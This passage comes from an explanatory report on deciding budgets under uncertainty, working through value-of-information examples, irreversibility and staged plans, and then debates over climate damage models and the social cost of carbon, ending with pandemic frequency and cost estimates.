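The formula for learning about one input also covers a study that may give the wrong answer. The answers k are the study's possible results, and the ministry updates p once it sees the result. Suppose p is 50% and the study has an 80% chance of being right, whichever world the ministry is in. A positive result raises p to 80% and the best budget to 20.8. A negative result lowers p to 20% and the best budget to 6.9. On average, the ministry saves 26.1 compared with doing nothing if it runs the study and 23.9 if it doesn't, so the study is worth 2.2.

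| Chance that the study is right | Value at p = 50% |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 |
| 80% | 2.2 |
| 90% | 5.1 |
| 95% | 7.3 |
| 100% | 9.6 |

A study's value falls much faster than its accuracy. A study that is right four times in five is worth less than a quarter as much as one that is always right, because even a negative result leaves a 20% chance that the danger is real and preventable.

When a project is all-or-nothing, a weak study can be worth nothing. The ministry should build the sea wall if p is above 25%. If p starts at 50% and a study that is right 70% of the time comes back negative, p falls only to 30%, so the ministry still builds the wall. The study has to be right more than 75% of the time to be worth anything.

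### Why cautious rules can raise the value

The value of an answer also depends on the rule the ministry would follow without it. Suppose the only doubt is whether the danger exists, and p is 5%. An expected-value ministry spends nothing, and a perfect answer is worth 3.3. If the ministry must also keep the total cost at or below 40 when the danger is real, it has to spend at least 13.2. The answer is then worth 12.8, because it would very probably show that the spending is unnecessary.

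McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012) found a similar effect in the version of DICE with a possible collapse of the Atlantic circulation. They compared expected utility with two rules that also count the average of the worst 1% of outcomes. One rule takes a weighted average of the worst-1% average and the overall average, and the other sets a floor on the worst-1% average. The two rules gave almost identical paths of emissions cuts.

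They then supposed that scientists would learn in 2075 whether the circulation is vulnerable. For a planner using expected utility, learning this barely changed the cuts, because the possible shutdown already had little effect on the best policy. For a planner with a moderate concern for the worst 1%, learning this changed the later cuts noticeably and was worth about 20% of a year's world output, or roughly $12 trillion in 2005.

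For a planner who cared only about the worst 1% of outcomes, the discovery again changed little. Those outcomes occur mainly when the climate is very sensitive to carbon dioxide, and such a planner makes deep cuts whatever happens to the Atlantic. So caution raised the value of the discovery only up to a point. The dollar figure is a rough guide at best, because it comes from a simple model with a sudden discovery on a fixed date. In *Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy*, Barnett, Brock and colleagues (2024) examine more generally when greater concern about uncertainty changes the social value of research and justifies earlier action.

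### The cost of waiting

So far the ministry has had its answers before it had to decide. Now suppose that the harm and the spending in the example are spread evenly over ten years, and that the ministry has to wait part of that time for an answer. If it spends nothing while it waits, it has no protection during the wait.

At p = 50%, committing to the best single budget at the start saves 23.9 compared with doing nothing. Knowing the answer from the start would save 33.5. If the answer takes t years and the ministry spends nothing until then, it saves (1 − t/10) × 33.5. Waiting therefore beats committing at the start only if t is less than 2.9 years. At p = 90%, waiting is worthwhile only if the answer comes within 0.4 years.

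| p | Longest wait worth making | Saving from committing now | Saving from spending nothing for 3 years, then acting on the answer | Saving from spending while waiting 3 years, then adjusting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.7 years | 3.1 | 9.4 | 10.3 |
| 50% | 2.9 years | 23.9 | 23.4 | 30.6 |
| 90% | 0.4 years | 58.0 | 42.2 | 59.6 |

In the last column, the ministry spends at the rate that suits its current p, about 1.6 a year at p = 50%. When the answer arrives, it raises the rate to 2.3 a year or stops. This plan beats the other two at every p above 10%, as long as the ministry can change its spending from year to year at no cost.

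The economist David Friedman writes in *Climate* that uncertainty "is an argument against immediate action" if it will shrink over time. In support he cites William Nordhaus's estimate that waiting fifty years to deal with climate change, rather than following the best policy at once, would cost $4.1 trillion. Nordhaus took the figure as a reason to act immediately, but Friedman replies that, spread over 250 years, it comes to less than a tenth of a percent of world output.

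In the example, expecting to learn more is a reason to spend less now only if the ministry can't get the money back. If it can adjust its spending every year, the best amount to spend this year at p = 50% is 1.6 whether or not an answer is coming.

Friedman's recommendation is more moderate than his slogan. If we are confident that a tonne of carbon dioxide does at least $5 of harm, he says, we should now take every measure that costs less than $5 a tonne and wait for more information before adopting expensive ones. The ministry's advisers, whose estimates of p range from 15% to 40%, could likewise agree to start spending at the rate for a ten-year budget of 4, which is the best budget if p is 15%, and debate the rest later.

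### Money and harm that cannot be recovered

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) is the standard analysis of irreversible choices. It considers a government that can develop a piece of wild land now or leave it alone. Development is permanent, and nobody yet knows how much people will value the land in its natural state. If the government will know more later, leaving the land alone has an extra benefit, because the government can still develop it if the wilderness turns out to matter little. Economists call this benefit quasi-option value, which an OECD manual defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

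Preserving wild land is both cautious and reversible, but a ministry facing a possible disaster has no choice that is both. Money spent on specialised equipment cannot be recovered, and a disaster that happens while the ministry waits may be permanent.

Suppose the ministry has to buy equipment outright, the equipment protects until the end of the ten years, and buying it later costs just as much. The ministry will learn after three years whether the danger is preventable, and p is 20%. Spending the best budget now, 6.9, saves 3.1. Waiting for the answer saves 8.1, because the ministry then buys only if the danger is preventable. If no answer were coming, waiting three years and then buying would save only 0.6. The quasi-option value of waiting is therefore 8.1 minus 0.6, or 7.5.

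The coming answer itself improves the outcome by only 5.0, because a ministry that expected no answer would have bought at once and saved 3.1. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, shows that quasi-option value differs from the value of information, and that some results change when partial development is possible. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examines how the option value that firms face when making irreversible investments relates to Arrow and Fisher's option value.

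The ministry can also buy part of the equipment now. At p = 50%, a dollar spent now instead of in three years is wasted if there turns out to be nothing to prevent, which has a probability of one-half. If the danger is preventable, the ministry would have spent the dollar anyway, and spending it early prevents harm in the first three years. The best first purchase x balances the two:

0.5 = 0.5 × 3·e^(−x/10), so x = 10·ln 3 ≈ 11.0

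This is less than the 16.1 the ministry would buy if no answer were coming, but well above zero. The 3 in the formula comes from the 30% of the harm that falls in the first three years. If more of the harm comes early, the first purchase should be larger.

| Share of harm that falls before the answer | Buy now | Total purchase if the danger proves preventable |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 22.0 |
| 30% | 11.0 | 19.5 |
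| 50% or more | 16.1 | 16.1 |

If half or more of the harm would occur before the answer arrives, the ministry should buy as if no answer were coming. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (2023) reaches a similar result for pollution. The government should cut emissions of a pollutant that disperses slowly even with fairly low confidence that the damage will rise, but wait until it is more certain if the pollutant disperses quickly.

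Waiting also has to produce information. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whatever the government decided, but some remedies can be tested only by using them. In the earlier example with p = 20%, if the ministry gets its answer only by spending 2 on a pilot programme now, the pilot plan saves 7.6, compared with 3.1 for buying everything now and 0.6 for waiting and learning nothing, so the prospect of learning is a reason to spend sooner.

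### Staged plans with triggers

In a staged plan, the ministry makes a modest commitment first and specifies in advance what would make it expand or stop the spending. Paying to keep vaccine factories on standby is an example of a first stage.

During the Second World War, the US armed forces faced a small version of this problem when testing ammunition. Friedman recounts that statisticians advised testing a fixed number of rounds and rejecting the batch if too many were duds. A navy captain saw no point in firing the rest if the first fifty-one rounds were enough to fail the batch. Abraham Wald, who also developed the worst-case rule, worked out when to stop testing, and the result became known as sequential analysis.

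Lempert and Schlesinger (2000), in *Robust Strategies for Abating Climate Change*, argue for staged plans in climate policy. They call an observation that warns of the need to change strategy a signpost. In earlier work they had compared two fixed policies with an adaptive one. One fixed policy made no near-term emissions cuts, and the other returned emissions to about their 1990 level and held them there until mid-century. The adaptive policy started between the two, then switched to cuts at least as fast as the stricter fixed policy's if damage rose or cutting emissions became cheaper quickly enough. On average, the adaptive policy did significantly better than either fixed policy unless forecasts were about 95% accurate.

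The figure is lower in the ministry's example. If the ministry must buy equipment outright and an answer is due in three years, buying everything at the start is as good as buying in stages only when p is at least 70%. Either way, committing the full budget at once requires being fairly sure about the danger.

Lempert and Schlesinger argue that the analysis should cover the decision governments really face, which is how to begin and manage a long process. This is their answer to the possible objection that governments revise their policies anyway, so an analyst can simply calculate a new best policy every few years. They found that the choice of signposts affects the first step, because policymakers can trade off the size of early emissions cuts against how sure they want to be that damage is rising before they respond. They also criticise using greenhouse gas emissions as a signpost, because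 in the short term emissions depend far more on economic growth than on climate policy.

In the example, the signpost's reliability also affects the first purchase. If the answer after three years has only an 80% chance of being right, the best first purchase at p = 50% rises from 11.0 to 14.8, because the ministry can rely less on a later correction. The study is also worth much less.

| Study, at p = 50% | Value if equipment must be bought outright | Value if spending can change every year |
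|---|---|---|
| Certain answer now | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Certain answer in 3 years | 0.9 | 6.7 |
| 80% chance of being right, now | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 80% chance of being right, in 3 years | less than 0.1 | 1.6 |

A late answer is worth seven times as much to a ministry that can still change its spending. Leasing equipment or signing contracts it can cancel may therefore help more than a better study. If the ministry were sure to get an answer in three years, and could resell the equipment for two-fifths of its price if there was nothing to prevent, its first purchase would go back up to 16.1.

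Friedman's political objection, which applies to his own proposal too, is that governments often fail to respond to new information. The United States began requiring ethanol from maize in fuel partly to cut carbon dioxide emissions. Researchers later concluded that the requirement had not cut them, but it survived because, as he puts it, "farmers vote". Writing the trigger into law before anyone depends on the spending would help, though a later legislature can repeal it.

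### Adopting a risky technology while learning

Sometimes the precaution is to hold back something profitable, and society gives up the output it would have produced. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology, such as generative AI, that improves faster than the old one. The technology may turn out to be harmful. If it does, some of the sectors that have adopted it can't switch back, and the damage increases with how capable the technology has become.

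Society learns by watching. Let μ be the probability that a disaster is coming and λ the yearly rate at which it would arrive if so. While nothing goes wrong, μ falls at the rate

λμ(1 − μ)

Acemoglu and Lensman start μ, the probability that the new technology will cause a disaster, at 20%. They set λ, the rate at which the disaster arrives if there is one, at 5% a year, so it takes 20 years on average. After 20 years without a disaster, μ is about 8%, and after 40 years about 3%. The best plan lets the least dangerous sectors adopt first and adds others as μ falls. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one.

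If the technology's capability grows 1.8 percentage points faster, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster growth makes a disaster worse, because damage rises with capability. It also makes output in the distant future count for more, so a few years' delay matters less. Faster growth therefore slows adoption when the possible damage exceeds what the technology produces, but speeds it up when the damage is smaller.

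The dates depend heavily on the assumptions. The model assumes both technologies start out equally good, so society loses almost nothing by waiting at first. By the paper's formula, no sector should adopt for about the first 18 years in the slower-growth case. The model also assumes society learns at the same speed however many sectors adopt. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might teach people about misuse or safe use, which could justify trying the technology in a few sectors, much like the ministry's pilot.

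Firms that bear only part of the damage from a technology adopt it too early. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow learning both from use and from the passage of time. The regulator caps how far a firm may scale up the technology in each period and adjusts the cap as information arrives. The firm may know more than the regulator, and may gain more from success or lose less from failure than society does. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives a better worst-case guarantee across everything the firm might know or want. If the technology has a finite number of levels, this rule is also the only one with that guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

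This partly answers Friedman's worry about governments that don't follow through, although the regulator in the model cares only about society's welfare and doesn't have to face voters. The guarantee also covers only doubts about the firm, so the regulator still needs a starting probability that the technology is harmful to set the cap. Two regulators who disagree about that probability could impose different caps on the same firm.

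## Climate policy: what the dispute over integrated assessment models shows

Climate economists have argued for two decades over a result much like the ministry's. Some runs of their models give a carbon price of a few dollars a tonne and others give hundreds, and governments have had to choose a number anyway. The low results are just above zero because the first emissions cuts cost almost nothing, so the argument has been about whether to start with a low price or a high one.

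### How DICE arrives at a carbon price

DICE models the world as a single economy. Production emits carbon dioxide, which builds up and warms the planet, and the warming destroys a share of later output. An imaginary planner chooses how much to consume, invest and spend on cutting emissions in each period to maximize total welfare, with later years counting for less. On the best path, cutting the last tonne costs as much as the harm that tonne would have done. That harm is the social cost of carbon, and the planner sets the carbon price equal to it.

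Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, describe the latest version, DICE-2023. Damage rises with the square of warming and reaches 3.1% of output at 3°C. A technology that could replace all fossil fuels costs $515 per tonne of carbon dioxide in 2050. With the usual DICE cost curve, the price in 2050 and the cuts it brings about are linked by

price = 515 × (share of emissions cut)^1.6

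A price of $50 therefore cuts emissions by about 23%, and a price of $200 by about 55%.

Working out the harm from one more tonne takes the full model, but a rough shortcut shows what drives it:

price ≈ 2aT × Y × κ / (r − g)

Here aT² is the share of output lost at T degrees of warming, so 2aT is the extra share lost per extra degree. Y is a year's world output, κ is the warming that one tonne causes, r is the discount rate and g is the growth rate of output. Suppose warming is 2°C, output is $140 trillion and grows by 2% a year, and a trillion tonnes cause 0.45°C of warming. With DICE-2023's damage curve and its near-term discount rate of 4.5%, one tonne does about 87 cents of harm in the first year, and the price is $35.

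| Change to one input | Rough price per tonne |
|---|---|
| None | $35 |
| Discount rate 7% | $17 |
| Discount rate 3% | $87 |
| Damage half as large, close to the 2016 version of DICE | $17 |
| Damage of half of output at 3°C | $560 |
| Warming of 0.27°C per trillion tonnes | $12 |
| Warming of 0.63°C per trillion tonnes | $68 |

The warming response enters the calculation twice, because a more sensitive climate warms more with each extra tonne and is also already hotter when that tonne does its harm. As in Jones's condition, the inputs multiply. Combining the three low values gives about $3, and combining the three high values gives about $2,700.

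The models' inputs multiply one another, so each input matters most in runs where the social cost of carbon is already high. *Meta-emulation* (2025), a statistical analysis of that cost, estimated what happens when people discount future welfare by one more percentage point a year. The median estimate fell by $66 per tonne of carbon, or about $18 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The fall was about $3 near the bottom of the distribution and about $90 near the top.

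### Gradual cuts or early action

Nordhaus long argued for a carbon price that starts low and rises over the century. He reasoned that money invested elsewhere will grow, future people will be richer, and clean technology will get cheaper. Lemoine and Traeger rebuilt an earlier version of his DICE model in *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (2012). In their reconstruction, the best tax in 2015 was about $10 per tonne of carbon dioxide, and warming peaked at 3.3°C in 2187.

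The British economist Nicholas Stern reached the opposite conclusion in a 2006 review for the UK government. He estimated that cutting emissions would cost about 1% of world output a year and that doing nothing would cost at least 5%. Much of the difference came from the discount rate. Cai reports that Stern multiplied welfare by 0.999 for each year of delay, while DICE used 0.985. At those rates, welfare a century away gets 90% of its full weight in Stern's analysis and 22% in Nordhaus's, before either allows for future people being richer. Stern thought it wrong to count people for less because they are born later, while Nordhaus thought the rate should match the returns people actually get on investments.

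Nordhaus's and Stern's positions lead to different ways of handling a split. A ministry that follows Nordhaus weights all the runs, picks the policy that does best on average, and revises it as it learns. One that follows Stern first sets aside, on ethical grounds, the runs that depend on caring little about later generations. This removes many of the runs that recommend low spending, without any new evidence about the climate.

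The same argument continues over the discount rate in DICE-2023. Barrage and Nordhaus start from a 2% return on safe assets and add a risk premium of 2.5 points, because they judge that investments in cutting emissions share half the risk of the economy as a whole. In the shortcut above, a 2% discount rate equals the growth rate, so the price has no limit. The full model avoids this because growth slows, but its price still depends heavily on a judgement about how climate investments will pay off in good times and bad.

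### When the worst runs decide the average

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that cost-benefit analysis can fail for a reason unrelated to the discount rate. Economists commonly assume that an extra dollar is worth C^(−η) to someone who consumes C, with η around 2, so it is worth far more to the poor. If y is the logarithm of future consumption, a sure dollar in the future is worth the average of e^(−ηy) over the possible values of y.

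If y follows a bell curve, the probability of very bad outcomes falls faster than their harm grows, so the average of e^(−ηy) is finite. But the width of the curve is unknown, and estimating it from limited data gives y a fat-tailed distribution, in which the chance of an extreme outcome shrinks only like a power of y. As consumption falls towards zero, e^(−ηy) grows faster than any power shrinks, so the average is infinite. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. He set a minimum level of consumption rather than conclude that society should spend everything, and found that the answer then depended mostly on the level he chose.

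The same difficulty can arise in the ministry's example. Suppose the preventable loss is $100 billion with a probability of 10%, $1 trillion with a probability of 1%, $10 trillion with a probability of 0.1%, and so on. Each step adds $10 billion to the expected loss, so the total depends on the number of steps. With four steps, the expected loss is $40 billion and the best budget is about $14 billion. With eight steps, the expected loss is $80 billion and the best budget is about $21 billion. In a sweep of 1,000 runs, the third step would turn up about once and the fourth probably not at all, so the sweep would miss most of the runs that matter.

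This suggests checking any split result by doubling the number of runs to see whether the average harm settles, then calculating how much of that average comes from the worst 1% of runs. If that share is large, the proportion of runs in which spending nothing is best is almost irrelevant to the budget.

Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The value of an extra dollar must rise without limit as consumption falls, so that society would give up almost everything to remove even a tiny chance of ruin. The tail must also be fat enough, and it must carry through to consumption, which requires that the world be unable to notice the danger and change course. In the ministry's example, the fourth step is a loss of $100 trillion, roughly a year's world output, and the fifth would exceed all the world's wealth. Anyone who measures losses in money must therefore stop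 at about four steps and spend about $14 billion. Weitzman's side can answer that money is the wrong measure for the end of civilisation, which is again a disagreement about values.

The evidence on the climate has since moved somewhat towards Nordhaus's position. According to Cai, the IPCC narrowed its likely range for climate sensitivity from 1.5°C to 4.5°C in its fifth assessment to 2.5°C to 4.0°C in its 2021 report. Extreme warming now looks less likely than it did when Weitzman wrote, but uncertainty about what a given amount of warming would cost has grown.

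### Pindyck's charge of false precision

Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, wrote in 2013 that integrated assessment models are "close to useless as tools for policy analysis". He objected that modellers can get almost any answer by choosing the discount rate, and that the damage curves have no basis in theory or data. He also objected that the models give no information about the chance of a catastrophe, which he considered the most important factor. He argued that their precise output gives a false impression of knowledge.

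The damage figure in DICE-2023 partly supports him. Of the 3.1% loss at 3°C, 1.6 points come from a survey of published studies and 1 point from a study of tipping points. The remaining 0.5 is what Barrage and Nordhaus call a judgemental adjustment for impacts that the studies leave out. They say the curve is not suitable above about 4°C. At 6°C it gives a loss of about 12% of output, while a curve Weitzman proposed in 2012 gives 50%. No data can show which is closer to the truth.

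If Pindyck is right, the two peaks in a sweep reflect the modellers' choices, and averaging them hides those choices. He would drop the large model and ask experts directly how likely a catastrophe is, how bad it would be, and how much it is worth paying to avoid it. This makes clear where the numbers come from, but it doesn't remove the disagreement. When he surveyed economists and climate scientists, the average social cost of carbon was about $200 a tonne, but it fell to between $80 and $100 when he dropped outliers and kept the most confident experts.

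### Putting the risk inside the model

Other economists kept the models but assumed that the planner was uncertain. Crost and Traeger's work on damages showed that this uncertainty could make the best policy either stricter or looser.

Lemoine and Traeger gave the planner a tipping point at an unknown temperature. They considered two kinds. One raises climate sensitivity from 3°C to as much as 6°C, for instance because thawing ground releases methane. The other weakens the oceans and forests that take carbon dioxide out of the air. The threshold was equally likely to lie anywhere between the highest temperature so far and 4.27°C, so the chance of crossing it as warming goes from T to T′ is

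(T′ − T) / (4.27 − T)

A rise of 0.1°C carries a 3% risk when warming is at 1°C and an 8% risk at 3°C, because each safe step rules out part of the range and makes the next step riskier.

The strongest tipping points raised the best 2015 carbon tax from about $10 to $13.50 or $14, which Lemoine and Traeger describe as an increase of around 40%. Peak warming fell from 3.3°C to 2.8°C with the feedback and to 3.0°C with the weakened sinks. Most of the tax increase came from the planner's wish to make crossing the threshold less likely. Lemoine and Traeger also made the planner averse to ambiguity about where the threshold was. With tipping points of middling strength, even extreme aversion added only 6% to the 2015 tax. Aversion raised the tax because the risk in any one year is small, but it can lower the tax when the risk is large.

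The 40% depends on the assumed range of threshold temperatures. When Lemoine and Traeger let the threshold lie as high as 9°C, the tax fell back towards its level without tipping points, and with a limit of 3°C it reached $16.50. They also allowed only one tipping point at a time. According to Cai, a 2016 study included five tipping points that can trigger one another, among them the loss of the Greenland ice sheet and the dieback of the Amazon, and this raised the initial social cost of carbon nearly eightfold. Passing one tipping point can also raise the cost abruptly if it makes the others more likely.

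The carbon price after a tipping point depends on what the tipping point changes. In Lemoine and Traeger's model, the planner cuts emissions much more sharply after crossing the feedback threshold. In the models Cai describes with a single tipping point that lowers output, the social cost of carbon drops as soon as the tipping occurs, because spending can no longer prevent it.

Barnett, Brock and colleagues (2024), in *How Should Climate Change Uncertainty Impact Social Valuation and Policy?*, modeled a planner that could cut emissions or pay for research that might produce a fully clean technology such as nuclear fusion. They looked at four sources of uncertainty: how emissions warm the planet, how warming harms the economy, how quickly research succeeds, and how the economy grows. Uncertainty about research mattered most. As the planner became more worried that its models were wrong, it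 raised research spending substantially and emissions cuts much less.

This result comes from a deliberately simple model in which one breakthrough removes the need for fossil fuels. Barnett and colleagues note that a planner with extreme enough doubts about research would lose interest in it. Still, the finding fits the ministry's problem. When many models recommend spending nothing because the existing remedy is weak, caution should raise the budget for finding a better remedy before it raises the budget for the existing one.

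### Three models, one official number

In 2010 a US government interagency group set out to estimate a single value for the social cost of carbon that every agency could use. It used three models, DICE, PAGE (developed by the Cambridge economist Chris Hope) and FUND (begun by Richard Tol). The group used the same five scenarios for population, income and emissions in all three, and the same distribution of climate sensitivity. At each of three discount rates, it ran each model 10,000 times per scenario and averaged the results, giving every model and scenario equal weight.

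At a 3% discount rate, the official figure for emissions in 2010, an average across the three models, was $21 per tonne of carbon dioxide. DICE and PAGE each averaged close to $30. FUND averaged about $6, partly because it includes larger benefits from mild warming, such as better harvests and lower heating bills. The official figure therefore fell in the gap between FUND's average and the other two.

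Averaging was still the right kind of calculation for single regulations, since the group gave every model the same emissions paths, but the weights were its weak point. Leaving out FUND would have raised the figure from $21 to about $29, and adding a second model like it would have lowered it to about $17. The group had picked the three best-known models, which drew on much of the same damage research, so weighting them equally was a matter of convenience.

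The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the method in 2017 and recommended that analysts instead build each step (population and income, climate, damage, discounting) separately from the best research on that step. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) describes several changes to the official value in the following years.

| Year | Basis | Value per tonne of carbon dioxide |
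|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Average of three models, worldwide harm, 2.5% discount rate | $50 for 2030 emissions |
| 2019 | Similar models, harm to the United States only, 3% and 7% | $1 to $8 |
| 2021 | The group's estimates reinstated, 2.5% | $89 for 2030 emissions |
| 2023 | New method from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), 1.5% to 2.5% | $140 to $380 for 2030 emissions |
| 2025 | No uniform value | None |

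The dollars are from different years, but inflation explains little of the movement. Two choices, the discount rate and whose harm counts, account for most of the fall in 2019. The 2023 revision followed the Academies' advice but still averaged three damage estimates with equal weight. The estimates were close, so the weights hardly mattered. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, which also followed the advice, found an average of $185, with a 5% to 95% range of $44 to $413. The average was 3.6 times the official figure at the time, $51.

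President Trump disbanded the interagency group again in January 2025. In May, Clark (2025), the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies how to proceed in a memo, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"*. He wrote that cases where agencies need to put a dollar value on emissions would be "few to none", and that agencies that have to count emissions should not value them in money because the uncertainties "are too great". Chemnick (2025), in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*, reported that the memo revoked a value of $190 a tonne.

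Clark's premise resembles Pindyck's, but a cost-benefit analysis that leaves out a harm gives the same result as one that values it at zero. Zero is far below the $44 to $413 range. It also matches the most extreme position in the scientific dispute, since van der Ploeg and Rezai found a carbon price of zero only for a planner certain that emissions do not warm the planet.

In February 2026, the EPA repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles and its 2009 finding that these gases endanger the public. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) notes that the agency's 2024 analyses found net benefits from the standards, while three of the four scenarios in its 2026 analysis found net benefits from repealing them. *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, from the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, says the EPA left out climate costs because the warming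 from this one repeal would be smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. The institute replied that small changes add up across many policies and that analysts should include the uncertainty in their calculations.

The institute estimated that repealing the standards for cars and light trucks would cost $700 billion or more by 2050, while the EPA claimed a gain of as much as $1 trillion. Climate harm explains only part of that gap, because the EPA also counted just 2.5 years of drivers' fuel savings. In November 2026, Resources for the Future estimated that air pollution from repealing the car and power plant standards would add about $780 billion in costs.

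### A wider range of damage estimates, and one retraction

While the official number swung, estimates of climate damage also diverged. *Die Kosten des Klimawandels*, a German press briefing by Auffhammer, Schwarze and Seneviratne (2026), compares two recent studies. DICE-2023 puts the loss at 3°C of warming at about 3% of output. A paper by Adrien Bilal and a co-author, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2026, puts it at about half of output in 2100. The methods differ in whether they use global or local temperatures, whether they include extreme weather and adaptation, and whether warming lowers output once or slows growth permanently. The last choice matters a great deal because a small loss of growth each year compounds.

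A third estimate has since been retracted. In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research reported in *Nature* that warming would cut world income by 19% by mid-century, a loss of $38 trillion a year, and by 62% by 2100. The EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* notes that a network of central banks had based new scenarios on the study.

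Three researchers at Stanford then reran the analysis, removing one country at a time. The Daily Herald reported that each removal barely changed the result until they took out Uzbekistan. *Data glitch in Uzbek GDP skews major climate damage forecast*, in The Daily Climate, describes how the data showed that country's economy collapsing by about 90% in 2000 and rebounding a decade later. Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss fell from 19% to 6% by 2050 and from 62% to 23% by 2100.

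After correcting the data and the method, the original team got 17%, and the likely range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025). The journal judged the changes too large for a correction, and the team retracted the paper in December 2025 and said it would resubmit. Christof Schötz, who also works at the Potsdam Institute, had raised a second problem, arguing in *Matters Arising* (2025) that the study treated regions whose economies move together as separate evidence and so understated its uncertainty. He told Retraction Watch (2025) that the revision did not fix this, because it allowed only for links between nearby regions.

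Newer work has not made the estimates converge. In *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages*, published online in November 2026, Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner found that accounting for uneven warming across the seasons adds about 16% to projected damage.

### Which advice held up

The retraction can be used to test the decision rules. Suppose the ministry has estimates of 30, 200 and 620 for a preventable loss. These stand for losses of 3%, 20% and 62% of output, roughly the figures from DICE-2023, the earlier studies the Stanford group used for comparison, and the retracted result for 2100. The ministry sets its budget, and then the third estimate falls to 230.

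| Rule | Budget before | Budget after | Largest regret if the ministry kept its first budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case rule | 41.3 | 31.4 | 20.8 |
| Expected value, equal weights | 33.4 | 27.3 | 13.5 |
| Minimax regret | 29.7 | 22.8 | 10.2 |

All three budgets fell by about a fifth or a quarter, although the loss behind the top estimate fell by almost two-thirds. The worst-case budget rested entirely on the faulty number and would have wasted the most. The ranking in the last column is partly a result of the method, because minimax regret minimises the quantity shown there. But the ministry would also have had a warning if it had copied the Stanford group's check by rerunning its rule with each estimate left out in turn.

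The actual policy advice fared unevenly. The carbon price recommended by best-guess optimisation changed with every revision. The DICE damage curve almost doubled between the 2016 and 2023 versions, so a government that followed the earlier ones would have started with too low a price by the standards of the later one. That is less of a failure if the government then raises the price, as Nordhaus always intended. Stern's advice has held up better than the discount rate he used to reach it. His estimate of the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide, $85 in 2000 prices, looked extreme to many economists in 2006. The EPA's estimate of $190 is higher even after inflation, although the agency discounted the future more than Stern did.

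Pindyck was right that the models are imprecise. An official value that goes from $50 to a few dollars, then to $190 and then to nothing is a poor guide to the harm from a tonne of carbon. His claim that the models are useless is weaker, because nearly every version supports a price well above zero, which is the least policymakers need to know.

The regret and robustness studies produced the most stable recommendations. DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad got the same choice of discount rate under nine combinations of damage and cost, and the four robust paths from Ferrari and colleagues all kept warming below 2°C. These studies had already varied the inputs that later changed. Most of them date from 2022 or after, though, so there has been little time for new evidence to contradict them. A better test is Lempert's study from around 2000, which favoured a carbon tax combined with subsidies for clean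 technology in most of the futures it considered. Solar power has since become far cheaper, after years of heavy subsidy in several countries, while carbon taxes have remained hard to pass. A government that had pursued both policies would still have gained from the subsidies.

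## Pandemic preparedness: setting a real budget under the same split

A pandemic budget depends on the same two unknowns as the ministry's example, how large the danger is and how much of it spending can remove. The evidence is better than for extinction from AI, because people have recorded epidemics for centuries and Covid-19 tested many countries' preparations at once. But serious estimates of the danger still differ more than tenfold.

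### How often large pandemics come

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, compiled a record of epidemics since 1600 and measured each one's intensity in deaths per year per thousand people worldwide. The 1918 flu had an intensity of 5.7, and Covid had an intensity of 0.33 in its first 72 weeks. They assumed that the mix of small and large epidemics has stayed the same for four centuries while the number per year has changed, so they estimated the mix from the full record and the current frequency from the 20 years to 2019.

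The mix has a very fat tail. An epidemic ten times as intense is only about five times as rare, so larger epidemics contribute more expected deaths than smaller ones. The average would be infinite if there were no limit on the number of people who could die. This is close to the problem Weitzman raised for climate change, except that here some data support the shape of the tail.

*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* originally estimated that a pandemic as intense as Covid occurs once in 59 years and one like the 1918 flu once in 400. Its data page, *A Global Epidemics Dataset (1500-2020)* (2021), mentions an error in the code, and the journal published *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023). Fixing the code lowered both estimated frequencies by more than half, to once in 129 years and about once in 880.

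The paper's best-known number, the chance of living through an extreme pandemic, also fell in the revision, from 38% to 17%. Both figures are for a 100-year life and a pandemic eight times as intense as Covid, which is how bad Marani and colleagues thought Covid might have been without lockdowns and other restrictions.

### What the danger costs in an average year

Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, used these frequencies to estimate pandemic losses in dollars. They valued a death at $1.3 million, a world average, and added lost output and the future earnings that children lose when schools close. The expected loss is $712 billion a year, 73% of it from deaths.

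| Change to the calculation | Expected loss per year, billions |
|---|---|
| None | $712 |
| Pandemics half as frequent | $356 |
| Worst possible pandemic half as intense | $494 |
| Worst possible pandemic twice as intense | $836 |
| No upper limit short of human extinction | $1,486 |
| Discount rate of 6% instead of 4% | $582 |
| Discount rate of 2% | $2,136 |

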